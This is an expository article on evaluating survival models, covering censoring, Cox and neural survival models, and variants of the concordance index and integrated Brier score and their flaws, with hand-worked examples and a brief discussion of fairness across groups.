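# The concordance index and the integrated Brier score for survival models, and what they can show about fairness

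## What does a survival model predict, and what does censoring hide?

Survival analysis is the branch of statistics that studies how long it takes for an event to happen. Its name comes from early work on death, but the event can also be a cancer relapse, a machine failure or a new criminal offence. A survival model uses recorded facts about a person to predict when the event will happen. These predictions could help a hospital plan treatment or a court decide on bail.

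Researchers mostly judge these models by two scores. The concordance index measures how well a model ranks people from earliest event to latest, and the integrated Brier score measures how accurate its predicted probabilities are. Fairness research also uses both scores to measure how much accuracy a model loses when its developers train it to treat groups alike. Both scores must account for the many people for whom researchers never observed the event.

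### Survival data

*An Introduction to Deep Survival Analysis Models for Predicting Time-to-Event Outcomes* (Chen, 2024) describes the standard form of the data. Each person has a set of features x (age, blood tests, perhaps a scan), an observed time, and an event indicator, which is 1 if the event happened at that time and 0 if observation stopped at that time before the event happened.

In a study of coma patients in intensive care, the event might be waking up. Time is measured from each patient's admission, so patients admitted in different years all start at time zero. A patient who wakes on day 6 is recorded with time 6 and indicator 1. A patient who is still unconscious on day 10, when the study ends, is recorded with time 10 and indicator 0. The second record is an example of *right censoring*, which means that the event time is known only to be later than the last observation. Each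 patient has an event time T and a censoring time C, and the data show only the smaller of the two and which one it is.

Censoring often affects most of a data set. *DeepHit* (Lee, Zame and colleagues, 2018) tests a model on the records of 60,400 heart-transplant patients, 51.3% of whom were censored. *Position* (Lillelund, Qi and colleagues, 2026) cites a 23-year study of prostate cancer in which roughly 68–80% of the men did not die of the disease and so count as censored.

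Suppose 100 patients enter a study and 20 die in the first year. At the end of that year, 40 of the 80 survivors move to another city and the researchers lose touch with them. Of the 40 who stay, 10 die in the second year. If the movers are as healthy as the stayers, a quarter of them will also die in the second year. That makes 20 + 10 + 10 = 40 deaths, so the chance of dying within two years is 40%. Two simpler calculations give wrong answers. Leaving the movers out gives 30 deaths among 60 patients, or 50%, and counting them as survivors gives 30 deaths among 100 patients, or 30%.

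An analyst who drops the movers has 60 patients and 30 deaths, and reports 50%. This is too high because every mover survived the first year, so dropping them removes only survivors. An analyst who keeps the movers but counts them as event-free has 100 patients and 30 deaths, and reports 30%. This is too low because some movers died without being observed. In *Hazards Constitute Key Quantities for Analyzing, Interpreting and Understanding Time‐to‐Event Data*, Beyersmann, Schmoor and Schumacher (2025) describe the second error in general terms: the proportion of observed events estimates the probability that an event both happens and is observed, which is smaller than the probability that it happens. They add that reports of side effects in clinical trials still commonly use this proportion.

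Dropping censored people also harms a prediction model. Chen points out that a coma patient who has not woken may have highly abnormal brain activity, which makes waking much less likely. A training set of only patients who woke would contain few such patients, so a model could learn little about them.

### The survival function and the hazard

We get the correct answer in the example by working year by year and counting only the people still under observation. In the first year 80 of 100 survive, and in the second year 30 of 40 do. Multiplying these proportions gives 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.60, a 60% chance of surviving two years. The Kaplan–Meier estimator, a standard tool in survival analysis, applies the same multiplication at each time when someone has the event.

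That estimate describes a whole population, whereas a survival model makes predictions for individuals. Its output is usually the *survival function* S(t|x), the predicted probability that a person with features x has not had the event by time t. Plotted against t, this curve starts at 1 and never rises. It can be summarized in a single number by the predicted median survival time, which is when the curve crosses one half. For a person at low risk, however, the curve may stay above one half for the whole period the data cover.

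Many models arrive at the curve through the *hazard* h(t|x). This is the rate at which the event happens at time t among people with features x who have got that far without it. The curve follows from the hazard by adding up the hazard over time and taking a negative exponential:

S(t|x) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ h(u|x) du)

If the hazard is a constant 0.2 per year, for example, the probability of surviving one year is exp(−0.2), about 0.82, and that of surviving five years is exp(−1), about 0.37. The hazard is a rate per unit of time, not a probability, so it can exceed 1.

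Beyersmann and colleagues explain that analysts work through the hazard because it concerns only people who have survived so far. An analyst can therefore estimate it from those still under observation, under fairly general conditions on the censoring. The yearly fractions in the example, 20 out of 100 and then 10 out of 40, are a coarse version of the hazard.

### The Cox model and its successors

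The best-known survival model is the Cox proportional hazards model of 1972, which splits the hazard into two factors:

h(t|x) = h₀(t) · exp(f(x))

The *baseline hazard* h₀(t) depends only on time, and the *risk score* f(x) depends only on the person's features. In Cox's original version, f(x) is a weighted sum of the features; later versions such as DeepSurv compute it with a neural network. The standard procedure fits the risk score first and then estimates the baseline hazard (Hu and Chen, 2024, *Fairness in Survival Analysis with Distributionally Robust Optimization*).

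Because of this split, the ratio between two patients' hazards stays the same over time. If one patient's risk score is 0.69 higher than another's, the first patient's hazard is twice the second's in the first week and still twice as high ten years later. If the second patient has an 80% chance of surviving to some date, the first has a 64% chance (0.8 squared). Their predicted survival curves therefore never cross, and the model ranks people in the same order at every date. But a dangerous operation may raise a patient's hazard for a month and then lower it for years, and a single fixed risk score cannot represent both effects.

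Newer models predict the whole curve without the Cox form. DeepHit divides time into intervals and uses a neural network to assign each interval a probability that the event falls in it. SODEN, introduced by Tang, Ma and colleagues (2020), keeps time continuous. A neural network computes the hazard at each moment, and a numerical solver for differential equations adds it up into a survival curve. Under either model, two people's curves can cross, so that one person is at greater risk of an event within a year and the other at greater risk within ten.

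### Three assumptions about censoring

The 40% figure in the example depended on the assumption that the movers were as healthy as the stayers. Analysts make some such assumption whenever they use censored data, and Lillelund and colleagues distinguish three cases.

*Random censoring* means the censoring time is unrelated to the event time. This happens, for example, when a study reaches its planned end date or a patient moves away for reasons unrelated to health. Censored patients then face the same future risk as those who remain under observation.

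*Independent censoring* means that the event time and the censoring time are unrelated once the features are known. In a cancer study, patients with high-grade tumours may die sooner and also miss more follow-up visits, so leaving early is associated with dying early across the whole study. A model can account for this link if the data include tumour grade and leaving is unrelated to survival among patients with the same grade.

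*Dependent censoring* means that the event time and the censoring time are related even after accounting for the recorded features. Suppose some patients stop coming to the clinic because they have become too weak to travel, and no recorded feature reflects their decline. Among patients with the same recorded features, those who stop coming then have a worse outlook than those who stay.

Authors use different names for the middle case. Beyersmann and colleagues use "independent censoring" for a weaker condition from the mathematics of event counts, which also covers trials that stop after a planned number of events. Machine learning researchers usually use the narrower meaning, that the censoring time and the event time are unrelated once the features are known. The narrower meaning is also the one that matters for the two scores.

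The data alone cannot show which of the three holds in a given data set. In the example, two-year survival is 60% if the 40 movers resembled the stayers. It is 30% if all 40 left because they were dying and died within the year, and 70% if they left because they had recovered and none of them died in the second year. The researchers' files are identical in all three cases because they stop at the point where the cases begin to differ.

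Tsiatis proved a general result of this kind in 1975 for competing causes of death, where death from one cause hides when the others would have occurred. Censoring hides the event time in the same way. The theorem, which Heckman and Honoré (1989) build on in *The identifiability of the competing risks model*, holds that for any set of dependent event times, there is a set of independent ones that produces exactly the same observations. The observed times therefore cannot show that an assumption of independence is wrong.

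An analyst can partly check from the records whether censoring is random. If patients with high-grade tumours both die sooner and drop out more often, random censoring is hard to defend. But no one can check from the records whether something unrecorded also links dropping out to dying. An analyst needs outside knowledge for that, such as the reasons patients gave for leaving or a later search of death registers.

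Researchers choose an assumption about censoring. Lee and colleagues assume that it is completely random, while Hu and Chen assume that it is independent given the features. Lillelund and colleagues consider random censoring rarely justifiable in practice. The choice affects evaluation as well as training, because the test data also include censored people. The usual remedy is to give extra weight to some of those who remain under observation, but how well this works depends on whether the assumption holds.

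### Ranking people and getting the probabilities right

Discrimination and calibration are two ways to judge predicted survival curves. *Discrimination* is how well a model separates people with earlier events from people with later ones. *Calibration* is how closely predicted probabilities match observed frequencies.

Suppose a model gives each patient in one group of 100 a 90% chance of surviving the year, and each patient in a second group of 100 a 70% chance. If 70 patients in the first group and 50 in the second survive, the model discriminates but is poorly calibrated. A model that gave all 200 patients a 60% chance would match the total of 120 survivors exactly but would not discriminate between them.

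A Cox model can rank people correctly and still predict the wrong survival probabilities, because the ranking depends only on the risk score, whereas the probabilities also depend on the baseline hazard. If an analyst's estimate of the baseline hazard is twice the true value and everything else is correct, the ranking is still perfect, but each predicted survival probability is the square of the true one. A patient whose true chance of survival is 0.9 gets 0.81, which is somewhat too pessimistic, and one whose true chance is 0.6 gets 0.36, which is far too pessimistic.

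### Accuracy for whom?

A model can be accurate on average and still predict poorly for some people. Research on fairness therefore looks at groups defined by *sensitive attributes*, which are features such as race, gender or age. Hu and Chen give the example of a court that uses predicted times to reoffending to decide on bail, and may want those predictions to be similarly accurate across races. If they are not, people of one race will more often stay in jail, or go free, because of a mistaken prediction. Similarly, if a hospital schedules check-ups by predicted time to relapse, a group with less accurate predictions will more often have its check-ups at the wrong time.

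A fairness criterion can require a survival model to be similarly accurate across groups or to make similar predictions for them. Chen uses age as an example. Older people tend to die sooner, so it would make no sense to require a model to predict similar times until death for people above and below 65. Equal accuracy in the two age groups is a better notion of fairness there. Before anyone computes a score or adds a penalty for unfairness to the training, somebody still has to decide where to divide age into groups and whether to look at combinations such as older women of one race.

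### Five patients

We can calculate both scores by hand for five invented patients. The event is death, and a model has predicted each patient's probability of surviving 3.5 years.

| Patient | Observed time (years) | Event indicator | Status at 3.5 years | Predicted probability of surviving 3.5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | dead | 0.2 |
| B | 2 | 0 | unknown | 0.5 |
| C | 3 | 1 | dead | 0.6 |
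| D | 4 | 1 | alive | 0.4 |
| E | 5 | 0 | alive | 0.9 |

B and E are both censored, but at 3.5 years only B's status is unknown. E was alive at year 5, so E was also alive at year 3.5. B left the study at year 2 and may have died before year 3.5.

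## What does the time-dependent concordance index measure?

The concordance index, or C-index, is the share of pairs of people that a model ranks in the right order. Harrell and colleagues proposed it in 1982, and it is still the most common score for survival models. Lillelund and colleagues cite a 2023 finding that more than 80% of survival studies use it as their main measure. The time-dependent version, C-td, changes one step of the calculation so that the index also works for models whose predicted survival curves cross.

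### Counting pairs

Harrell's version needs one risk score M(x) for each person, with higher scores for people whom the model expects to have the event sooner. Sierra, McLean and colleagues (2025), in *The C-index Multiverse*, define the index as a probability. For two randomly chosen people i and j with event times Tᵢ and Tⱼ, it is

C = P( M(xᵢ) > M(xⱼ) | Tᵢ < Tⱼ )

The index is the probability that, of two people, the one who has the event first has the higher risk score. Random scores give 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

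Researchers estimate this probability by counting pairs, but censoring makes some pairs unusable. A pair is *comparable* if the person with the earlier recorded time had the event at that time, because we then know who had the event first. A comparable pair is *concordant* if the model gave that person the higher risk score. Harrell's C-index is the number of concordant pairs divided by the number of comparable pairs.

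The five invented patients form ten pairs. If their predicted curves do not cross, we can rank them by their predicted probability of surviving 3.5 years. The order from highest risk to lowest is A (0.2), D (0.4), B (0.5), C (0.6), and E (0.9).

| Patient with the earlier time | Later patients | Comparable pairs | Ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, died in year 1 | B, C, D, E | 4 | 4 |
| B, left in year 2 | C, D, E | 0 | – |
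| C, died in year 3 | D, E | 2 | 1 |
| D, died in year 4 | E | 1 | 1 |

The model ranks 6 of the 7 comparable pairs correctly, so its C-index is 6/7, or 0.857. It wrongly gives C a better chance of survival than D, who lived a year longer. B's pairs with C, D and E are not comparable because B may have died soon after leaving or may still be alive. B still counts in the pair with A, since B was alive when A died.

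The excluded pairs depend on who leaves the study and when, so the estimate can differ from the probability it is meant to measure. Uno and colleagues designed a weighted version to correct for this.

### When the predicted curves cross

A single risk score works well if one person is at higher risk than another throughout. Suppose instead that a model makes these predictions for two new patients:

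| Patient | Probability of surviving 2 years | Probability of surviving 5 years |
|---|---|---|
| F | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| G | 0.8 | 0.3 |

F might be about to have a dangerous operation that will help in the long run, while G goes without it. F is more likely to die within two years, and G is more likely to die within five. Any single score has to rank one of them as riskier, and which one depends on the score. F is riskier if we rank by two-year survival, but G is riskier if we rank by predicted median survival time, since G's survival curve falls to one half before year 5.

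Antolini, Boracchi and Biganzoli (2005), in *A time dependent discrimination index for survival data*, avoid the choice by comparing the curves themselves. Their index is

C-td = P( S(Tᵢ|xᵢ) < S(Tᵢ|xⱼ) | Tᵢ < Tⱼ )

For each comparable pair, we compare the two people's predicted survival at the time of the first event. The pair is concordant if the person who had that event had the lower predicted survival. If F dies at year 2 and G lives longer, the pair is concordant, because predicted survival at year 2 is 0.6 for F and 0.8 for G. If G dies at year 5 and F lives longer, the pair is also concordant, because predicted survival at year 5 is 0.3 for G and 0.5 for F. If F dies at year 5 and G lives longer, the pair is discordant, because F has the higher predicted survival at that time.

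The comparison date therefore varies from pair to pair, and the analyst does not choose it. Antolini and colleagues applied the index to breast cancer relapse, using a model built on 596 patients in Milan and tested on 175 others.

A Cox model's predicted survival curves never cross, so the patient with the higher risk score has the lower curve at every date. C-td therefore scores each pair the same way as Harrell's index. The two indices can differ only for models whose curves can cross, such as DeepHit and SODEN.

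### The index ignores the size of the predictions

The C-index depends only on how the predictions rank people. If we change the predictions but keep everyone in the same order, the score stays the same.

Suppose a faulty program raises every predicted survival probability to the fourth power, which quadruples everyone's predicted hazard. The predictions for A, D, B, C and E become 0.002, 0.026, 0.063, 0.130 and 0.656. The order is unchanged, so the C-index is still 0.857, although patient C's predicted chance of surviving 3.5 years has fallen from 60% to 13%. C-td also stays the same, because the fourth power preserves the order of the curves at every date. Lillelund and colleagues give a similar example, in which a model predicts every event time to be twice its true value and still ranks everyone correctly.

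This matters when researchers want accurate probabilities but report only a C-index. Lillelund and colleagues reviewed 92 survival papers from 2023 to 2025 and judged that about 72% used measures that did not fit their stated aims, often without stating or correcting for their assumptions about censoring. One example is a model for predicting survival in acute lymphoblastic leukaemia, which its developers evaluated only with Harrell's index.

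In *The C-index illusion*, Da Silva and Alvares (2026) looked for the problem in three published studies from outside medicine. These predicted when hard drives would fail, when borrowers would default on peer-to-peer loans, and when people would stop using question-and-answer websites. All three reported a C-index but no measure of calibration. Da Silva and Alvares rebuilt the models from public data and tested five hypotheses they had fixed in advance.

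The hard-drive model, a Cox model, had the highest score. The rebuilt version had a C-index of 0.9595, close to the published 0.958. Da Silva and Alvares then checked its probabilities with a test called D-calibration. If predicted curves are right, a tenth of all events should happen while the person's (or drive's) curve is between 1 and 0.9, another tenth while it is between 0.9 and 0.8, and so on. The hard-drive model failed this test, with a p-value of about 10⁻¹³⁶. It also predicted too few failures at each of three dates:

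| Months | Predicted failures | Actual failures |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 3.13% | 4.30% |
| 24 | 8.29% | 9.63% |
| 36 | 12.41% | 14.55% |

An operator who ordered spare drives for the first year from these predictions would have bought about 560 and needed 766.

The p-value is tiny largely because the data set has almost 18,000 drives. In the D-calibration test, the largest gap in any tenth was 2.8 percentage points. Da Silva and Alvares measured calibration on the same drives they had used to fit the model, because their attempt to fit it on a separate training set failed. All seven models they examined across the three studies failed D-calibration, with average gaps between 0.9 and 3.3 percentage points. So a C-index of 0.96 did not guarantee accurate probabilities, but most errors were moderate.

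They also expected the C-index and the integrated Brier score to rank models differently, but the evidence for this was weak. The two rankings agreed for the hard drives and the websites. For the loans, the model with the higher C-index (0.656 against 0.650) had the worse integrated Brier score (0.547 against 0.481, where lower is better), but with only two models compared, this could easily happen by chance.

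Much of the hard-drive model's ranking came from how long the drives had been running. Removing three measures of age and use together lowered its C-index from 0.960 to 0.868. Removing any one feature made little difference, so the results did not support the hypothesis that the high C-index came from a single feature. The last two hypotheses were partly supported. Treating early loan repayment as censoring overstated the one-year default rate (22.2% instead of 20.0%), and one website model made larger errors at later dates, although its advantage over a simple Kaplan–Meier estimate did not shrink.

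### How a wrong model can beat the true one

A score is called *proper* if no wrong model can score better than the true one. A proper score might be safe for choosing between models even if it ignores calibration. Blanche, Kattan and Gerds (2018), in *The c-index is not proper for the evaluation of t-year predicted risks*, show that the C-index is not proper for evaluating predictions of the risk of an event within a fixed period, such as death within ten years.

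Suppose, for example, that every patient has a 60% chance of dying this year. Half have a disease that can kill them this year only in January, and the other half have one that can kill them only in December. The true model predicts a 60% risk for everyone. All its predictions are tied, and a tie usually counts as half a point, so its C-index is 0.5. A wrong model predicts 80% for the January patients and 40% for the December patients.

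If we follow one patient from each half for the year, the January patient has a 60% chance of dying, in which case the wrong model has ranked the pair correctly. The chance that the January patient survives and the December patient dies is 24% (0.4 × 0.6), in which case the model has ranked the pair incorrectly. Otherwise, both survive. The wrong model therefore correctly ranks 0.60/0.84, or 71%, of the pairs in which someone dies. It scores higher than the true model even though each of its predictions is off by 20 percentage points.

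Blanche and colleagues' counterexample works in the same way, with a continuous marker in place of the two diseases. The marker affects when events happen, but the true one-year risk is 63% for every marker value. The true risks have a C-index of 50%, while a Cox model based on the marker has a C-index of 61.9%. The C-index measures how well predictions match the order of event times, whereas a one-year risk concerns only whether the event happens within the year.

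Blanche and colleagues also prove that the true risks get the highest possible C-index if people's true hazards stay in the same order throughout the follow-up. This condition is met if the real process follows a Cox model, but researchers cannot fully check whether it does. Using a Cox model for the predictions does not guarantee that the real process follows one, and the wrong model in the counterexample was itself a Cox model.

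For risks by a fixed date, they recommend the time-dependent area under the ROC curve instead. This is the probability that a person who has the event by that date had a higher predicted risk than a person who does not. It is proper, although it too depends only on the order of the predicted risks. In their counterexample, both the true risks and the wrong model score 50%.

C-td compares the curves at each event time instead of at one fixed date, but it can also favour a wrong model. Suppose that the predictions for F and G are exactly right and that both curves fall in straight lines between years 2 and 5, crossing at year 3.5. Between years 2 and 3.5, G's hazard is four to five times F's, so if both are still alive, G is much more likely to die first. But G's curve is still higher then, so C-td counts G's death as a ranking error. This happens because a survival curve adds up all the risk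 since the start, including the early danger that F has already survived, while who will have the next event depends on the hazard at that moment.

Gandy and Matcham (2022) generalize this result in *A Proper Concordance Index for Time-Varying Risk*. Under independent censoring, a concordance index gives the true model the highest expected score only if the index ranks the people in each pair by their hazards at the time of the pair's first event. C-td ranks them by survival probability, so when hazards cross, it can give another model a higher expected score than the true one.

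They tested this on 100 simulated data sets of 2,000 people in two groups. One group had a constant hazard of 0.5, and the other had a hazard that rose steadily from zero, passing 0.5 at time 0.5. The true model had an average C-td of 0.53, while two wrong models each averaged 0.57. The true model did not have the highest C-td in any data set. The true survival curves do not cross until time 1, long after the hazards cross. In the wrong models, the survival curves cross at about time 0.5, so these models happen to rank the groups correctly for longer.

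Gandy and Matcham therefore propose comparing predicted hazards instead of predicted survival. On their index, the true model got the top score of 0.57, but so did a model that made one group's hazard ten times too high after time 0.5, because that error didn't change the order of the hazards. They built the simulation to show that C-td can fail, and they say further studies are needed to establish how typical such cases are.

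### Different versions, different winners

"The C-index" in a paper may refer to any of several calculations. *Avoiding C-hacking when evaluating survival distribution predictions with discrimination measures* (Sonabend, Bender and Vollmer, 2021) warns that researchers can, deliberately or not, pick the version that makes their own model look better. The paper calls this "C-hacking", after the "p-hacking" of statistical tests.

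They used a standard data set about rats to compare a Cox model with a random survival forest, which averages the survival curves from many decision trees. A forest gives no risk score, so anyone who uses Harrell's index must first reduce each averaged curve to a single number.

| Version of the index | Cox model | Random survival forest |
|---|---|---|
| C-td | 0.852 | 0.757 |
| Harrell's, using expected mortality | 0.859 | 0.878 |
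| Harrell's, using survival at a randomly chosen date | 0.859 | 0.851 |
| Harrell's, using survival at the forest's best date | 0.859 | 0.897 |
| Harrell's, using a naive mean survival time | 0.141 | 0.104 |

Expected mortality is the sum of the predicted cumulative hazard over all observed times. When it is used to rank patients, the forest scores higher than the Cox model, but with C-td the forest scores almost 0.1 lower. The Cox model's score hardly changes because its predicted survival curves never cross. The small difference between 0.852 and 0.859 probably comes from how ties are treated.

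The last row shows the error that results from calculating a mean time only from the part of the predicted curve that the study covers. Most rats were still free of the event when the study ended, so the predicted curves stop far above zero. The calculation therefore leaves out most of the probability for low-risk animals and makes their expected times look short. This reverses the ranking, and the Cox model's 0.141 is exactly 1 minus 0.859.

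Sonabend and colleagues advise researchers to choose one version of the concordance index before the experiment and state which they chose, or to report several. They prefer to reduce a survival curve to one number using expected mortality, because this doesn't require guessing what happens after the study ends. They also warn against comparing one model's C-td with another model's Harrell's index.

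Sierra and colleagues found similar reversals in data on 1,937 breast cancer patients. They compared five models using ten functions from R and Python packages. DeepHit consistently ranked first by C-td and last by the versions that need a single risk score. They think this is probably because DeepHit's training rewards it for ordering pairs much as C-td does.

Two programs that are supposed to calculate the same version of the index can give different results, often because they treat ties differently. Suppose our model had given patients C and D the same survival probability of 0.55. A program that gives half a point for tied predictions would report 6.5/7, or 0.929, and one that gives nothing would report 0.857. Sierra and colleagues also found that the pysurvival package reports whichever is larger, C or 1 − C, so a model that ranks 70% of pairs wrongly would get a respectable score of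 0.7. The pycox package calculates a modified C-td unless the user asks for Antolini's original.

### When an order is enough

Some decisions only require ranking patients by risk. A clinic with forty patients on a waiting list and ten free places this week has to decide which ten are most urgent. It would choose the same ten with a model that makes everyone's hazard four times too high as with a correct one. Gandy and Matcham mention deciding the order in which to treat patients as a use for such measures, and Blanche and colleagues accept that the C-index may still be valuable when the aim is to predict the order of events. Harrell's index also works for models that produce risk scores but not probabilities, and it is easy to explain to doctors.

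Even for a waiting list, the index is a rough guide, because it gives the same weight to misordering two low-risk patients as to misordering the most urgent patient and the least urgent. Hartman and Richards (2026), in *Smooth Concordance Metrics for Survival Models*, add that pairs with very similar risks often make up most of the pairs counted. As a result, adding a medically important predictor to a model may barely change its C-index.

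They propose to estimate how the chance of a correct ranking grows with the gap between two risk scores. If Rᵢ and Rⱼ are the scores, their basic formula is

P( Tᵢ < Tⱼ | Rᵢ − Rⱼ ) = exp(ν(Rᵢ − Rⱼ)) / (1 + exp(ν(Rᵢ − Rⱼ)))

The number ν, estimated from the comparable pairs, measures how quickly the model's ranking becomes reliable as the gap between two people's scores widens. For a perfectly specified Cox model, ν is 1, and the person with the higher score has the event first in 52% of pairs with a gap of 0.1, 67% of pairs with a gap of 0.69 (where one hazard is twice the other), and 88% of pairs with a gap of 2.

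The ordinary C-index averages these percentages over all the gaps in the population. Even a perfect model therefore scores low if everyone has a similar risk, because who has the event first is then largely random. A C-index of 0.65 may be poor in a population where risk varies widely but close to the best possible where it varies little.

Earlier researchers had modified the index in related ways. In 2013 Chen and colleagues replaced the yes-or-no count with a smooth curve so that a computer could train models to maximise the index. In 2021 Devlin and Heller proposed a version restricted to pairs whose event times differ by more than a chosen amount. Hartman and Richards look at gaps in risk scores instead, because a doctor making a decision knows the scores but not yet the event times.

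In their simulations, the smooth measure changed much more than the C-index when they added useful predictors. It can also detect some errors in the size of predictions. If a Cox model is correct except that its risk scores are twice as far apart as they should be, ν falls to 0.5 while the C-index stays the same. But ν cannot detect an error in the overall level of risk, because multiplying everyone's hazard by four adds the same constant to every risk score and leaves the gaps between scores unchanged.

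## What does the integrated Brier score measure?

The Brier score measures how far predicted probabilities are from what happened. Glenn Brier introduced it in 1950 to grade weather forecasts. In survival analysis, it compares each person's predicted probability of surviving to a chosen date with that person's status on the date, which is 1 if alive and 0 if dead. The score is the average squared difference, so lower is better. The integrated Brier score (IBS) averages the Brier score over a range of dates.

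If nobody is censored, the Brier score at time t for n people is

BS(t) = (1/n) Σᵢ ( 1{Tᵢ > t} − S(t|xᵢ) )²

The term 1{Tᵢ > t} is 1 if person i is still alive at time t and 0 otherwise. Someone with a predicted survival probability of 0.9 adds 0.01 to the sum if alive and 0.81 if dead, so confident mistakes add the most. Predicting 0.5 for everyone always gives a score of 0.25.

### How the weights handle censoring

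We can't use this formula for patient B, whose status at 3.5 years is unknown. In 1999 Graf and colleagues adapted the score to censored data by leaving such people out and giving more weight to others. If Yᵢ is a person's observed time and δᵢ the event indicator, their version is

BS(t) = (1/n) Σᵢ [ S(t|xᵢ)² · 1{Yᵢ ≤ t, δᵢ = 1} / G(Yᵢ) + (1 − S(t|xᵢ))² · 1{Yᵢ > t} / G(t) ]

Here G(t) is the probability of remaining uncensored up to time t. Analysts usually estimate it with the Kaplan–Meier method, treating censoring as the event and deaths as the end of observation. Each person then falls into one of three cases:

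- Someone who died by time t has status 0. The squared error is S(t|x)², and the weight is 1/G at the time of death.
- Someone still under observation after time t has status 1. The squared error is (1 − S(t|x))², and the weight is 1/G(t).
- Someone censored by time t has an unknown status and a weight of 0.

B is the only one of the five patients censored before 3.5 years. Four patients, including B, were under observation when B left at year 2, so G falls from 1 to 3/4 then and stays there until year 5.

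| Patient | Status at 3.5 years | Predicted survival | Squared error | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | dead | 0.2 | 0.04 | 1 | 0.040 |
| B | unknown | 0.5 | – | 0 | 0 |
| C | dead | 0.6 | 0.36 | 4/3 | 0.480 |
| D | alive | 0.4 | 0.36 | 4/3 | 0.480 |
| E | alive | 0.9 | 0.01 | 4/3 | 0.013 |

The contributions add up to 1.013, and dividing by five gives a Brier score of 0.203. The weights add up to 5 because C, D and E each carry a third of B's weight as well as their own. As *Machine Learning for Survival Analysis* (2017) points out, censored people still affect the score indirectly, because analysts use their data to estimate G.

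*Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data* (Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues, 2026) derives Graf's weights in a way that explains why A's and C's differ, even though both died. Suppose we score only people whose censoring time is later than 3.5 years. D and E qualify, and B does not. We never learn when A and C would have left the study, but we can estimate the chance that they would have stayed until 3.5 years. That chance is 3/4 for A, who died in year 1. It is 1 for C, who died after B left, because nobody left between year 3 and year 3.5. So A counts for 3/4 of a person, and C, D and E count fully. Dividing these values by G(3.5), which is 3/4, gives Graf's weights.

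Without this correction, the dead would count too much, because they count at every later date, while people who are censored stop counting when they leave. *Survival Regression with Proper Scoring Rules and Monotonic Neural Networks* (Rindt, Hu and colleagues, 2021) shows the effect on the survival-CRPS, which is the integrated Brier score without the weights. If a study censors everyone at year 5, a model can improve its survival-CRPS by predicting that nobody survives beyond year 5. In one of the paper's simulations, a false model scored 1.646 and the true one 3.884, where lower is better. Of the 92 survival papers that Lillelund and colleagues reviewed, 26 used a weighted Brier score and 10 an unweighted one.

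### What the concordance index misses

We can compare the model's score with the scores of other predictions for the same five patients. The Kaplan–Meier forecast doesn't use the patients' features and gives each patient the survival curve of the whole population. At 3.5 years, the survival probability on that curve is 0.533.

| Predictions | Brier score at 3.5 years | C-index |
|---|---|---|
| The model | 0.203 | 0.857 |
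| Kaplan–Meier forecast, 0.533 for everyone | 0.249 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 for everyone | 0.250 | 0.5 |
| The model, with every prediction raised to the fourth power | 0.289 | 0.857 |

The fourth-power error from the previous section doesn't affect the C-index, but it makes the Brier score worse than that of a forecast that uses no information about the patients. Most of the increase in the score comes from patient D, who was alive at 3.5 years. D's predicted survival falls from 0.4 to 0.026, which raises D's contribution from 0.480 to 1.266. Patient C's contribution falls from 0.480 to 0.022, because C did die and the faulty prediction was more pessimistic. The Brier score therefore penalises wrong probabilities on average, but not in every case.

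To see why, suppose a person's true probability of surviving to time t is q and the model predicts p. The expected squared error is

p²(1 − q) + (1 − p)²q = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The term q(1 − q) doesn't depend on the prediction, so the expected score is lowest when p = q. The Brier score is therefore proper when there is no censoring. In the earlier example of the January and December diseases, a wrong model that was off by 20 percentage points for everyone had a better C-index than the true model. The Brier score at the end of the year ranks the two models correctly, with an expected 0.24 for the true model and 0.28 for the wrong one.

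### From one date to a range of dates

A Brier score at 3.5 years says nothing about predictions for year 1 or year 5. The integrated version covers a range from t₁ to t₂:

IBS = 1/(t₂ − t₁) · ∫ BS(t) dt, with the integral running from t₁ to t₂

The result depends heavily on the range. For the five patients, the Kaplan–Meier forecast has a Brier score of 0 in the first year, when everyone is alive, 0.160 from year 1 to year 3, 0.249 from year 3 to year 4, and 0.196 from year 4 to year 5. The same forecast for the same patients can therefore have any of these integrated scores:

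| Range and method | Integrated Brier score |
|---|---|
| Years 0 to 3 | 0.107 |
| Years 0 to 4 | 0.142 |
| Years 0 to 5 | 0.153 |
| Years 1 to 5 | 0.191 |
| Years 0 to 5, not divided by the length, time in years | 0.764 |
| Years 0 to 5, not divided by the length, time in months | 9.17 |

Programs usually approximate the integral from scores at a grid of dates, which can change the result again. For years 0 to 4, the exact value is 0.142, but joining the yearly scores with straight lines gives 0.167, and using only years 0, 2 and 4 gives 0.129. The grid matters less in large data sets, where the score changes more smoothly over time.

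Published papers differ in all these choices. According to Rindt and colleagues, the range typically runs from zero to the last observed time. *Neural networks to predict survival from RNA-seq data in oncology* (2021) also ends the range there. In *When Are Scoring Rules Proper?* (2022), Zobolas, Sonabend and colleagues define the score without dividing by the length of the range, but in one experiment they do divide, and they use 50 dates between the 5th and 80th percentiles of the observed times. In another they use 100 dates up to the 90th percentile.

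Averaging over a long range of dates can also hide errors at the dates that matter. In one simulation by Rindt and colleagues, the true model had a Brier score of 0.220 at time 4 but an integrated score of 0.032, so the average must include many dates that were much easier to predict. A hospital interested in five-year survival learns more from the Brier score at five years.

Few people are still under observation at the end of the range. If G has fallen to 0.05, each of them counts as 20 people, so a few patients can decide the result. Zobolas and colleagues advise ending the range at about the 80th or 90th percentile of the observed times.

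### Calibration, discrimination and uncertainty

*Experimental Comparison of Ensemble Methods and Time-to-Event Analysis Models* (2024) uses the C-index to measure ranking and the integrated Brier score to measure calibration. But the Brier score also rewards discrimination. To see how much each contributes, we can group people by the prediction they received. Let q(p) be the share who survive among people with prediction p, and let q̄ be the share who survive overall. Then

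expected Brier score = average of (p − q(p))² − variance of q(p) + q̄(1 − q̄)

The average of (p − q(p))² is the calibration error. The variance of q(p) measures discrimination, which is how well the predictions separate people with different chances of survival. A larger variance lowers the score. The last term, q̄(1 − q̄), is the uncertainty in the population, which is the same for every model.

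Recall the two groups of 100 patients, of whom 70 and 50 survived the year. Four models for these patients would score as follows:

| Predicted survival in the two groups | Calibration error | Discrimination | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 70% | 0.0400 | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.2700 |
| 60% and 60% | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.2400 |
| 75% and 45% | 0.0025 | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.2325 |
| 70% and 50% | 0 | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.2300 |

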